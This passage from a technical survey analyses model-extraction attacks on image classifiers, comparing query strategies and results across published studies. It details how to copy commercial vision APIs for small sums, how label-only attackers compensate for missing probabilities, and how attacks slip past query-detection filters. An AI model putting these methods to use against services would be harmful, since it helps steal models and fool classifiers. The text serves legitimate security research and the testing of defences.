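When the target returns only a label, the loss becomes −log q, where q is the substitute's probability for that label. This loss also varies from image to image, but a high value can mean either that the substitute is wrong or that the image is ambiguous, and the attacker can't tell which from the label. The attacker could instead calculate a certainty margin from the substitute's probabilities, but this would measure the substitute's confidence, not the target's.

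The type of output the target returns limits how an attacker can choose queries. Random selection works the same way whether the target returns labels or probabilities, but searching for images that it recognises with confidence requires probabilities.

### How well the copies performed

Orekondy and colleagues attacked four classifiers they had trained themselves. All four were ResNet-34s (a standard design with 34 layers). Both these classifiers and the substitutes started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The Caltech256 classifier sorts pictures of everyday objects into 256 classes, the CUBS200 classifier recognises 200 bird species, and the Indoor67 classifier recognises 67 kinds of indoor scene. The Diabetic5 classifier grades damage to the retina on a five-step scale.

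ImageNet has a counterpart for 108 of the 256 object classes, 10 of the 67 scenes, 2 of the 200 birds and none of the retina grades. For comparison, the researchers also built a pooled collection of 2.2 million images, which combined ImageNet and OpenImages with the training images of all four targets. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 60,000 queries:

| Target | Target's own accuracy | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, adaptive | Pooled, random | Pooled, adaptive |
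|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 78.8 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 82.7 |
| CUBS200 | 76.5 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 74.7 |
| Indoor67 | 74.9 | 66.5 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| Diabetic5 | 58.1 | 47.7 | 44.6 | 48.9 | 48.3 |

With random photographs from ImageNet or OpenImages, the copies reached 81% to 96% of the target's accuracy. The bird result is the most surprising, since the photographs covered almost none of the target's classes. But the count of shared classes is a low estimate. ImageNet has a hummingbird category, for example, which Orekondy and colleagues didn't count because the target distinguishes three hummingbird species.

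The answers in the transfer set often look like nonsense. The Caltech256 target gave one ImageNet photograph a 0.77 probability of being a floppy disk, though the pool had no such class. Copies trained on answers like this could still recognise real floppy disks. The effect resembles the distillation experiment in which a network learned to recognise the digit 3 from soft labels on other digits.

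The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture. Knockoff Nets tested several substitute architectures against Caltech256 classifiers, and ResNet-34 copied a VGG-16 target about as well as VGG-16 copied a ResNet-34 target. Larger substitutes did better, and the small, older AlexNet did worst.

### When adaptive selection helps

Adaptive selection saved the most queries when the pool contained the target's own training images. On CUBS200 it needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random selection reached with 60,000. The target's roughly 6,000 training images make up less than 0.3% of the pooled collection, so 60,000 random draws would include only about 160 of them. The adaptive program found the bird images early, used them up, and then moved on to related categories such as "ostrich". Without the tree, a version that chose from a flat list of all 2,129 labels needed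 twice as many queries to reach 50% accuracy.

Using certainty alone as the reward worked best in this setting. Certainty is computed from the victim's output probabilities, so an attacker who receives only labels could not use the version of the adaptive attack that needed the fewest queries.

Adaptive selection had fewer useful images to find among unrelated photographs. It added 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points on the three targets other than Diabetic5, and the best reward combined all three quantities.

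On Diabetic5, adaptive selection mostly did slightly worse than random selection. Orekondy and colleagues attribute this to the target being confident about every image, so that the certainty reward differs little between queries. This may not be the whole explanation, since their appendix shows ImageNet photographs for which this target gave no class a probability above 0.35. The Diabetic5 test set has only 1,000 images, so gaps of one to three points could be due to chance.

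### A commercial service copied for 30 dollars

"Knockoff Nets" also reports an attack on a commercial service that returns attributes of faces. Services of this type then charged one to two dollars per thousand queries, so the 30 dollars the researchers spent would pay for 15,000 to 30,000 queries. Their copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy.

The service returns nothing for a picture without a face, so Orekondy and colleagues used faces instead of unrelated photographs. They queried it with 220,000 celebrity portraits in one version of the attack and 98,000 faces cropped from OpenImages in another, selecting the queries at random. The more varied OpenImages faces produced the better copy, which scored 0.82 on both test sets. They had no access to the service's own test data, so they took its answers for about 5,000 images and checked them by hand.

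### Accuracy without fidelity

Orekondy and colleagues measured the accuracy of their copies but not their fidelity. On Caltech256, the target classified 78.8% of test images correctly, and the copy made with random ImageNet queries classified 75.4% correctly. The copy's fidelity could therefore be anywhere from 54.2%, if the models never make a mistake on the same image, to 96.6%, if their mistakes coincide as far as possible. With the pooled collection, adaptive selection produced copies more accurate than the Caltech256 and Indoor67 targets, which rules out perfect fidelity for those copies.

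Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, measured both the copy's accuracy and its agreement with the target in attacks that used Knockoff Nets' random selection but received only labels. One of their targets classified 80.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The copy classified 83.0% correctly but agreed with the target on only 73.2%.

Copies tend to reproduce the target's correct answers much more often than its mistakes. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using labels for 45,000 of its original training images. The copy matched 98.4% of the target's correct predictions and 21.1% of its incorrect ones. Overall fidelity was still 93.5% because the target made few mistakes. The high accuracy of the Knockoff Nets copies is therefore weak evidence that they share the target's errors.

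### The objection of Atli and colleagues

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, examined whether the attack would work outside the conditions in which Orekondy and colleagues had tested it. They listed three assumptions behind the attack: that the attacker has a pretrained network to start from, an unlimited supply of natural images, and full probabilities from the target. They also tested the last assumption and found that copies are generally worse when the target returns only labels.

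A replication of the original experiments with 100,000 ImageNet queries largely confirmed their results. Copies of the Caltech256 and CUBS200 models reached 0.97 and 0.91 of the target's accuracy, while the Diabetic5 copy reached 0.75, lower than in the original experiments. Copies of two new targets, classifiers for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, reached 0.93 and 0.97.

All of these targets had themselves started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Atli and colleagues then attacked smaller networks that had learned their tasks from scratch:

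| Target | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy (ResNet-34) | Copy's accuracy (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

VGG-16 copied the pretrained ResNet-34 targets fairly well, so a mismatch in architecture can't explain the drop. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining either, because the targets trained from scratch had five or nine layers instead of 34 and were less accurate to begin with.

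The copies' accuracy also depended on the pool of query images. When Atli and colleagues queried the other four targets with retina images, the copies' accuracy fell to between 3.9% and 41.9%. Even with ImageNet, some classes received few examples. The CIFAR-10 target rarely predicted "deer" or "horse", and the copy classified 79% of horse images correctly, compared with 96% for the target.

These results show that a pool needs variety, but not that it must share classes with the target. Retina images all look much alike, and ImageNet shares no categories with the traffic-sign classifier, whose copy was among the best. In the original experiments, the accuracy of random selection hardly changed when Orekondy and colleagues varied how much of the target's data was in the pool. *DiMEx* (2026), which introduces a rival method, is therefore too strict when it lists a need for semantically similar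 public data as the attack's main limitation.

Overlap between the pool and the task also makes the attack harder to detect. Atli and colleagues trained a filter to separate the kind of image the target classifies from ImageNet photographs. It caught 93% of attack queries to the bird classifier and 99% of those to the traffic-sign and retina classifiers, and let through equally large shares of legitimate images. For Caltech256, whose everyday objects resemble those in ImageNet, it caught only 63% and wrongly blocked 44% of legitimate images. An attacker who knows the task and collects suitable photographs would get past any filter of this kind. Atli and colleagues consider such an attacker realistic and conclude that complex classifiers can be copied undetected.

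### Pretraining in later experiments

Later work supports the part of the objection about the attacker's own network. The 2025 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues identifies pretrained models as a part of the attacker's knowledge that earlier research had overlooked. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a pretrained ResNet-34 reached 81.8% fidelity to a pretrained target with 1,000 labelled queries, while a smaller network trained from scratch reached 48.2%. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. The need for a pretrained network is only a slight practical obstacle, because anyone can download pretrained weights.

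The same experiments give less support to the idea that an owner can protect a classifier by training it from scratch. Oliynyk and colleagues trained two ResNet-34 targets on CIFAR-10, one from scratch and one from pretrained weights, which removes the difference in size that complicates the earlier comparison. With 45,000 queries, a pretrained substitute reached 93.5% fidelity to the target trained from scratch and 96.8% to the pretrained one. However, these queries were the target's original training images. The researchers also tried artificial images and images from a similar dataset, but not unrelated photographs, so the large drop that Atli and colleagues saw with ImageNet queries may still be real.

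Raj and Varma tested extraction when both the attacker and the target's owner use stronger pretrained networks. Their attacker sent the target 5,000 random ImageNet photographs and used the returned labels to train a large vision transformer that had been pretrained on 14 million images. When the target was a CIFAR-10 classifier built on the same transformer, the copy agreed with it on 94.3% of test images, compared with 73.2% when the target was built on the small ResNet-18. They argue that building a classifier on a powerful public network makes it easier to steal, since the attacker can download the same network.

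In that comparison the owners had trained only the last layer of each target, a linear classifier whose inputs the attacker can calculate from the public network. If the service returned precise probabilities, the attacker could in principle recover that layer exactly by solving equations. When Raj and Varma retrained every layer of the targets, the advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared, with 94.0% agreement for a ResNet-34 target and 91.1% for a medium-sized transformer. On indoor scenes a gap remained, with 41.4% agreement for the ResNet-34 and 54.0% for the transformer. How much of the public network the owner leaves unchanged therefore seems to matter at least as much as how powerful that network is.

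Researchers still use the attack to test defences, often under the favourable conditions that Atli and colleagues described. *Gecko* (2026) presents a system for private predictions and tests it against an attack with ImageNet queries, full probabilities and a substitute that starts from the same pretrained network as the target. *CREDIT* (2026) proposes a way to prove ownership of a copied model and includes random querying as a weaker but realistic attack. A defence that passes such tests may still fail against an attacker who has photographs from the target's task.

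## Querying near the decision boundary: Jacobian-based augmentation

Jacobian-based augmentation, which Papernot and colleagues introduced three years before Knockoff Nets, starts with a few images from the target's task, perhaps ten per class. The attacker makes every further query by altering these images. The method needs neither the large pool of photographs that Knockoff Nets relies on nor the target's probabilities, which the adaptive version of Knockoff Nets also uses.

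This attacker wants adversarial examples. The standard methods for making them use the model's gradients, which nobody outside the service can calculate for the target. A substitute can stand in for the target if their decision boundaries roughly match, because an image that crosses one boundary will then probably cross the other. Papernot and colleagues first tried querying with random noise, but their substitutes failed to learn from the answers, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target had learned to classify. They then started from real images and altered them in directions that change the classifier's output.

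### The algorithm

The Jacobian of a network is a table of derivatives with one row for each class and one column for each pixel. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the output for class i changes as the value of pixel j increases. If F is the substitute and c is the label that the target gave to image x, the attacker makes a new image with the formula

x′ = x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[c])

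Here J_F(x)[c] is row c of the substitute's Jacobian at x. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number, so every pixel with a nonzero derivative moves up or down by the same amount, the step size λ. Papernot and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.1 for pixel values between 0 and 1. In each round of the attack, the attacker gets labels from the target, trains the substitute from scratch on all the labelled images, and uses the formula to add one altered copy of every image to the set.

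The set doubles each round, so n seeds grow to n × 2^ρ images after ρ rounds. The attacker already has labels for the older half, so a tutorial version of the attack, cleverhans-lab's *mnist_blackbox.py*, sends only the new half to the target. With 100 seeds and six rounds, the total is 6,400 queries.

The procedure uses the target's answer both as the label for training the substitute and to select the Jacobian row used to create the new image. Both uses require only the name of a class. The tutorial simulates its target on the same computer, so it has access to the probabilities, but it uses only the top class.

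### One step in numbers

Suppose the target is the logistic regression from the earlier example, with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.6, and the half-trained substitute has weights (1, −2) and bias 1.7. One image in the set has pixels (0.1, 0.7). The target labels it 1. The substitute gives class 1 a probability of 0.60, and the derivatives of that probability are 0.24 for the first pixel and −0.48 for the second. Their signs are +1 and −1, so with λ = 0.1 the formula gives (0.2, 0.6). A step in the opposite direction gives (0.0, 0.8).

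| Image | Substitute's probability of class 1 | Target's label |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (0.1, 0.7) | 0.60 | 1 |
| Step along the gradient, (0.2, 0.6) | 0.67 | 1 |
| Step against the gradient, (0.0, 0.8) | 0.52 | 0 |

The second step is more useful here because the substitute still puts (0.0, 0.8) in class 1, while the target puts it in class 0. The next round of training will move the substitute's boundary to correct this error.

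Published descriptions of the method differ on the direction of its step. The formula of Papernot and colleagues raises the substitute's output for the assigned class, which usually moves the sample away from the boundary. Juuti and colleagues describe a step that increases the training loss for the assigned class, which lowers that output and moves the sample toward the boundary. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) also describes the method as pushing samples toward the class boundaries.

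Papernot and colleagues refined the method to use both directions by reversing the sign of λ every few rounds. After nine rounds against a neural network for MNIST, this raised the substitute's agreement with the target from 78.0% to 89.3%. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their permitted range, so the program has to clip them. The reversal may also have helped by moving some images toward the boundary.

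Their other refinement limits the number of queries. After the first σ rounds, the attacker picks κ images at random in each round and alters only those. Starting from n seed images, ρ rounds then take n × 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries in total. With 100 seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. Combining the two refinements gave 82.9% agreement, better than the original method with all its queries.

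### Tests on hosted models

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers that three online services had trained on MNIST digits. They uploaded the training digits but had no access to the trained models' weights. MetaMind's service returned only labels, and its model was 94.97% accurate.

After six rounds, they made adversarial versions of the MNIST test digits with the fast gradient sign method. This method takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient of the substitute's loss. With ε = 0.3, the results were:

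| Seed images | Substitute's accuracy | Adversarial examples that MetaMind's model misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test digits | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The substitute from the trackpad digits was 14 percentage points less accurate, but its adversarial examples transferred almost as well. The same pattern appeared on traffic signs, with a target the researchers had trained themselves. A substitute trained from 500 seed images was 60.12% accurate and one trained from 1,000 was 71.42% accurate, yet examples from the less accurate one transferred at least as well. Papernot and colleagues conclude that a substitute's accuracy is not strongly correlated with how well its examples transfer.

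The misclassification rates include digits that the target would have misclassified even unaltered, about 5% in MetaMind's case. The rates also depend heavily on ε. Against a local MNIST model, 22% of the examples succeeded at ε = 0.25 and 85% at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.3, every pixel may change by almost a third of its range, although Papernot and colleagues judged that people could still read the digits.

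Amazon's and Google's models both had an accuracy of about 92%. Amazon's service returned probabilities, which the researchers discarded to keep to their assumption of a label-only attacker. Starting from 100 seeds, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression as substitutes for each. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that the hosted model misclassified at ε = 0.3:

| Queries | Substitute | Amazon | Google |
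|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation showed that its model was a logistic regression, which explains why the simpler substitute did so well after 800 queries. An attacker who kept the probabilities could in principle have used equation solving instead. For digits of 784 pixels, this would have taken 785 suitable queries, if the service passed the pixels to the model unchanged. With about the same number of queries, the label-only attacker got a substitute good enough to craft images that fooled the target.

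### Targets without useful gradients

The attack computes gradients on the substitute, so the target doesn't need to have a gradient. Papernot and colleagues also attacked a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a decision tree. After nine rounds of augmentation without refinements, neural-network substitutes agreed with the support vector machine on about 80% of test digits and with the nearest-neighbour classifier on about 82%. They agreed with the decision tree on only 63%, perhaps because its output changes in jumps.

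For the same reason, an owner gains little by hiding the target's gradients. Defensive distillation trains a classifier so that its output barely changes near its training images. This blocked the fast gradient sign method when the researchers applied it directly to the target. But adversarial examples made on a substitute succeeded at every distillation temperature they tried, because the substitute had learned from labels and had ordinary gradients.

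Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, gave a more mixed result. After the target had trained on perturbations of 0.15, adversarial examples with ε = 0.3 fooled it 10.1% of the time when crafted on the target itself and 38.5% when crafted on a substitute. After it had trained on perturbations of 0.3, examples crafted on the substitute fooled it only 1.3% of the time, because the target had become more robust and finding its boundary no longer helped much.

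### Changing the queries and the training

Juuti and colleagues found two weaknesses in the original attack. The first is that a step can lead back to an image the attacker has already sent. In the two-pixel example, the step toward the boundary led to (0.0, 0.8), which the target labelled 0. If training hardly changes the substitute, the next step toward the boundary leads back to (0.1, 0.7). Juuti and colleagues saw the same repetition in a toy problem with three classes, where the attack produced no new points after its first step.

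Their remedy is to pick a wrong class t at random for each new image and move toward it:

x′ = x − λ · sgn(∇ₓ L(F(x), t))

L(F(x), t) is the substitute's loss with t as the correct label, so reducing it raises the probability the substitute assigns to t. The attack also splits each step into several smaller ones and recalculates the gradient after each, which lets some pixels change more than others. The training set quadruples each round instead of doubling.

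The other weakness is the training, for which Papernot and colleagues used a fixed learning rate and ten passes through the data per round. Juuti and colleagues used cross-validation on the labelled seeds to choose the best of 30 combinations of learning rate and number of passes. They also used dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. With 100 MNIST seeds and no synthetic images, these changes raised agreement with the target from 40.0% to 82.9%.

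The next table compares the attacks after 102,400 queries on MNIST and 110,880 on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Every attack except the line search started from ten seeds per class. The colour attack shifts each colour channel up or down at random and does not use the substitute. Agreement is an F-score averaged over the classes (macro-averaged), so rare signs count as much as common ones.

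| Query strategy | MNIST agreement | MNIST targeted transferability | GTSRB agreement | GTSRB targeted transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line search from random pixels | 6.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Original Jacobian steps | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Random target classes, iterated steps | 97.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random colour changes | – | – | 62.5% | 27.5% |

On MNIST, much of the improvement came from tuning the training. In a label-only test with the original Jacobian steps, tuned training alone gave a targeted transferability of 28.3%. Random targets and iterated steps raised this to 32.6%, and the run that reached 39.3% also used steps 2.5 times as large. Papernot and colleagues had found that larger steps reduced transferability. Random targets may explain the difference, since they keep large steps from all going in the same direction.

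The traffic-sign results give cleaner evidence about the queries, because the colour attack and the random-target attack used the same tuned training. The colour attack's copy best matched the target's answers, but the random-target attack's copy was three times as good for making adversarial examples. In a labels-only comparison of the query methods, colour changes raised agreement by 24 percentage points over the original steps and lowered targeted transferability by 50 points. Juuti and colleagues suspect that the colour changes helped because photographs of signs vary greatly in contrast. On MNIST, where contrast hardly varies, the colour changes lowered both scores.

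The line search, adapted from a method by Tramèr and colleagues, used the target's probabilities but still produced the worst copies of the digit and sign classifiers. However, it reached the highest agreement on images of random pixels, which resemble its queries. A copy is thus most faithful in the region where the attacker has queried, and more informative answers can't compensate for querying the wrong region.

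Natural images are more valuable than altered ones. With 50 natural seeds per class and no altered images, agreement reached 93% on MNIST and 47% on GTSRB. The random-target attack reached the same agreement on GTSRB with ten seeds per class and more than 100,000 altered images.

The two teams also disagree about whether the attacker needs to know the target's architecture. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect. But in their own MNIST test at ε = 0.4, a substitute with the target's architecture had a transferability of 76%, while eight others had between 43% and 66%. Juuti and colleagues paired five architectures in every combination, and transferability fell in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs. Agreement with the target usually held up as long as the substitute was at least as complex as the target. An attacker who wants only to copy the target's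 answers can therefore choose a large network, but one who wants adversarial examples benefits from knowing the target's architecture.

### Later runs with probabilities

The method became known as a soft-label attack through later experiments. Juuti and colleagues trained substitutes on both hard and soft labels. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tested a defence that alters the target's probabilities, so they trained the Jacobian-based substitutes on its full probability output. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) did the same in *MAZE* when they compared the method with their own soft-label attack.

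These versions change only the training step. The formula for new queries still uses one class per image, although the probabilities can affect the queries by changing the substitute's gradients.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Isolation and Induction*, ran both versions under the same conditions, with 150 seeds from the target's training set and six rounds. Their results for undefended targets, with Knockoff Nets for comparison, give the accuracy of the copies:

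| Target | Jacobian-based, probabilities | Jacobian-based, labels | Knockoff Nets, probabilities | Knockoff Nets, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73.00% | 72.77% | 99.39% | 98.84% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.09% | 67.80% | 71.58% | 57.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.19% | 25.59% | 79.55% | 69.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.82% | 4.09% | 50.89% | 27.44% |

Using probabilities instead of hard labels raised the accuracy of the Jacobian-based attack's copies by at most 3.3 percentage points. One likely reason is that the attack queries the target with altered training images. The target often classifies these confidently, which makes its soft labels nearly the same as hard ones. On the CIFAR tasks, the copies were also so inaccurate that losing the probabilities could not lower their accuracy much.

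### Larger image tasks

Orekondy and colleagues found the same decline on harder tasks with a budget of 50,000 queries. They also tested JB-top3, a targeted variant based on the work of Juuti and colleagues. All attackers saw full probabilities, and the table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Target | Target's own accuracy | Original Jacobian steps | JB-top3 | Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 99.1 |
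| Fashion-MNIST | 92.0 | 38.7 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.0 | 28.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2 | 5.3 | 39.2 | 51.9 |
| CUBS200 (birds) | 80.4 | 6.8 | 21.5 | 65.1 |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 80.0 | 12.5 | 29.5 | 74.6 |

Kariyappa and colleagues attribute the weak results to queries that stay too close to the seeds. After six rounds, each seed has become 64 versions of the same picture. A few handwritten 3s cover much of the variety among 3s, but altering the pixels of one bird photograph doesn't show the bird from another angle or against another background. Kariyappa and colleagues saw no further improvement after the sixth round. The results for JB-top3 suggest that better steps can recover much of the loss on CIFAR-10, but far less on birds and everyday objects.

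Some of these tests also gave the attack very few seeds. Guo and colleagues used 150, which is one or two for each class of CIFAR-100. Kariyappa and colleagues started from 100 seeds for the 43 traffic signs and got a copy with 12.8% accuracy, whereas Papernot and colleagues had reached 71.4% with 1,000. The 71.4% is probably too high, because GTSRB contains many photographs of the same physical sign, and Papernot and colleagues, unlike Juuti and colleagues, didn't prevent photographs of one sign from appearing in both the seeds and the test images. *MAZE* also compares the attacks using unequal numbers of queries, 6,400 for the Jacobian-based attack and 30 million for the method it introduces.

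Another objection is that accuracy is the wrong measure for this attack. *HODA* (2021), a paper on detecting extraction, describes the attack's aim as raising fidelity in order to produce adversarial examples. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) left such attacks out of its tests of a defence because they approximate decision boundaries and don't aim to reproduce the target's performance. The objection is fair for the traffic signs, where substitutes with 60% to 71% accuracy produced examples that fooled the target about two-thirds of the time. It is less convincing for CIFAR-100, because a copy that classifies only 5% of images correctly can hardly have most of its boundaries in the right places.

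## How label-only attacks make up for missing probabilities

Jacobian-based augmentation works poorly for copying bird and object classifiers. Label-only attacks on harder tasks usually query with large collections of real photographs, as Knockoff Nets does. Some attackers collect more labels. Others choose the photographs more carefully, query again with altered versions to get a second label, or train the substitute partly on its own predictions.

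### Millions of labels

Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, sent about 3.4 million photographs from ImageNet and COCO, another public collection, to each target. They kept only the top class and trained a substitute on the results, with nothing to replace the probabilities. Target and substitute had the same architecture, VGG-16, and in the local tests both started from pretrained weights. The researchers also tried a smaller set of photographs from the target's own task, with the target's labels and with the true ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the classes:

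| Target | Target's own accuracy | Unrelated photographs | Task photographs | Both | Task photographs, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (7 classes) | 88.7 | 83.0 | 83.4 | 87.4 | 82.5 |
| Everyday objects (9 classes) | 95.3 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 82.1 |
| Crosswalks in satellite images (2 classes) | 95.8 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 92.8 |
| Microsoft's Azure Emotion API (7 classes) | 35.1 | 34.1 | 35.4 | 34.8 | – |

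ImageNet contains many cats, dogs and ships, so its photographs are not fully unrelated to the object classifier's task. The results for faces and crosswalks are better evidence that unrelated photographs can work. Task photographs helped most with faces. Attackers can often find such photographs, but only 18% of the 44 attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues tabulated used them.

Labelling the large collection through Microsoft's service cost $342 and took almost four days. The copy reached 97.3% of the service's accuracy, but the service was right only 35.1% of the time. With accuracies this low, the two models could in principle disagree on every image, and Correia-Silva and colleagues did not measure fidelity. They also note that all their tasks had few classes.

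### Choosing photographs by the substitute's scores

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ActiveThief*, reduced the number of queries to between 10,000 and 30,000 by choosing the photographs with active learning. The attacker first sends a random batch and trains a substitute on the labels. The substitute then predicts probabilities for every photograph the attacker has not yet sent, and a selection rule uses these to pick the next batch. The attacker retrains the substitute from scratch after each batch, usually for ten rounds. The researchers compared random selection with four rules:

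- The uncertainty rule picks the photographs for which the substitute's probabilities q have the highest entropy, −(q₁ log q₁ + … + qₖ log qₖ).
- K-center picks the photograph whose predicted probabilities are farthest from those of any photograph already chosen, adds it to the chosen set and repeats. This spreads the queries over different kinds of prediction.
- DFAL, short for DeepFool-based active learning, calculates how much each photograph must change before the substitute assigns it another class. It picks those that need the smallest change, and the attacker sends them unaltered.
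- The combined rule makes a shortlist with DFAL and applies K-center to it.

Suppose the attacker has already sent two photographs, for which the substitute now predicts (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for cat, dog and fox. Three others are available:

| Substitute's prediction | Entropy | Squared distance to the nearest chosen photograph |
|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.52 | 0.004 |
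| (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 1.08 | 0.376 |
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | 0.39 | 1.445 |

The uncertainty rule picks the middle photograph. K-center picks the last one, because the substitute classifies neither of the photographs already sent as a fox.

Every number in this table comes from the substitute, which runs on the attacker's computer and always gives full probabilities. The rules therefore work whether the target returns probabilities or labels, unlike the certainty reward in Knockoff Nets. However, training on hard labels makes a substitute overconfident, which can distort the scores.

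In the main experiments the target returned only labels, the substitute had the target's architecture, and the queries came from 120,000 small ImageNet photographs. Fidelity, in per cent, was:

| Target | Queries | Random | Uncertainty | K-center | DFAL | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 91.64 | 94.64 | 95.80 | 95.75 | 95.40 |
| MNIST | 30,000 | 97.36 | 97.38 | 97.95 | 97.80 | 98.18 |
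| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 63.75 | 63.36 | 64.20 | 62.49 | 61.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 76.82 | 76.75 | 78.26 | 77.00 | 78.36 |
| Traffic signs | 10,000 | 67.72 | 67.30 | 70.89 | 72.71 | 70.79 |
| Traffic signs | 30,000 | 83.84 | 85.49 | 85.93 | 83.98 | 86.71 |

Careful query selection makes label-only attacks more effective, but it is a weak substitute for probabilities. The best selection rule in each row beats random selection by 0.5 to 5 percentage points, but an attacker wouldn't know beforehand which rule that was. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries, K-center added less than half a point, whereas access to the target's probabilities added 13 points.

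Natural photographs also help the attacker avoid detection. Pal and colleagues tested their attack against a detector by Juuti and colleagues, which checks for unnatural patterns in the distances between queries. It detected the Jacobian-based attack after 210 to 710 queries but had not detected Pal and colleagues' attack after 30,000.

### Five substitutes instead of one

Early in an attack, a single substitute has seen few labels and may choose its next queries badly. *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues) therefore trains five networks of different designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, on the same labels. It tests two ways of choosing queries. Consensus entropy is the entropy of the five networks' averaged probabilities. Label disagreement uses only each network's top class and takes the entropy of the share of networks choosing each class. If four networks answer "ship" and one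 answers "truck", the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all five differed.

The target was a ResNet-34 that returned only labels, and the attacker had 30,000 queries from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The five networks decided the final answer by majority vote. Each cell gives accuracy and then fidelity, in per cent:

| Target (own accuracy) | Random selection | Consensus entropy | Label disagreement |
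|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (92.2) | 75.6 / 76.9 | 81.9 / 83.0 | 82.9 / 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (61.4) | 43.0 / 42.8 | 48.6 / 49.9 | 47.9 / 48.0 |
| Caltech256 (78.4) | 59.0 / 61.2 | 62.8 / 64.9 | 64.8 / 66.1 |
| CUBS200 (77.1) | 33.8 / 36.9 | 38.8 / 41.7 | 33.3 / 36.5 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 probably comes mostly from stronger pretrained networks and from the vote, and better queries seem to explain little of it. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-34 in the ensemble reached at best 74.2% accuracy, slightly less than random selection in the table. EfficientNet, the strongest of the five on ImageNet, reached 87.6% accuracy and 87.1% fidelity by itself, beating the whole ensemble.

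EfficientNet was also a poor source of adversarial examples. Jindal and colleagues made them with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps along the gradient, and let each pixel change by at most 8/255 of its range. The examples from EfficientNet had a transferability of 54.8%, compared with 97.6% for those from the ResNet-34 substitute. Jindal and colleagues conclude that EfficientNet is not a valid copy, because it matches the target's answers but not its decision boundaries.

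### Erasing part of a photograph

An attacker can also get information about other classes by altering a photograph and querying the classifier again. In an example from *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a bird classifier gave an ImageNet photograph a probability of 0.136 for "Anna hummingbird" and 0.117 for "common yellowthroat". An attacker who receives only the label sees "Anna hummingbird". But the two probabilities depended on different parts of the picture, so covering the part that suggests a hummingbird may change the label to "common yellowthroat".

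The attacker can't see which part the target relies on and uses the substitute to estimate it:

1. A method called Grad-CAM makes a heat map of the regions that most support the substitute's top class. It multiplies each internal feature map Aᵏ by a weight αₖ, the average derivative of the class's score with respect to the values in that map. The heat map is max(0, α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …).
2. The program fills a rectangle with random pixel values, choosing its centre at random but favouring the hot regions. It does this several times for each photograph.
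3. It keeps the version in which the substitute gives the target's original label the lowest probability.
4. Of the versions kept, it sends the target those for which the substitute is most confident in its top class.
5. The attacker trains the substitute on both the original and the erased photographs, each with the target's label.

Suppose the target labelled a photograph "cat", and the substitute gives "cat" probabilities of 0.72, 0.31 and 0.55 on three partly erased versions. The program keeps the version with the lowest probability, 0.31. If the substitute gives "dog" 0.65 on that version, the version is a good candidate for a query.

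If erasing part of a picture changes the target's label, the new label shows which class the target assigns to the rest of the picture. If the label stays the same, the substitute may have been relying on the wrong region, and training it on both versions can correct this. Either result gives the attacker new information but takes another query. The new label may not be the original picture's second most likely class, because the erased version is a different image and its random pixels may also affect the label.

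### Soft labels from the substitute

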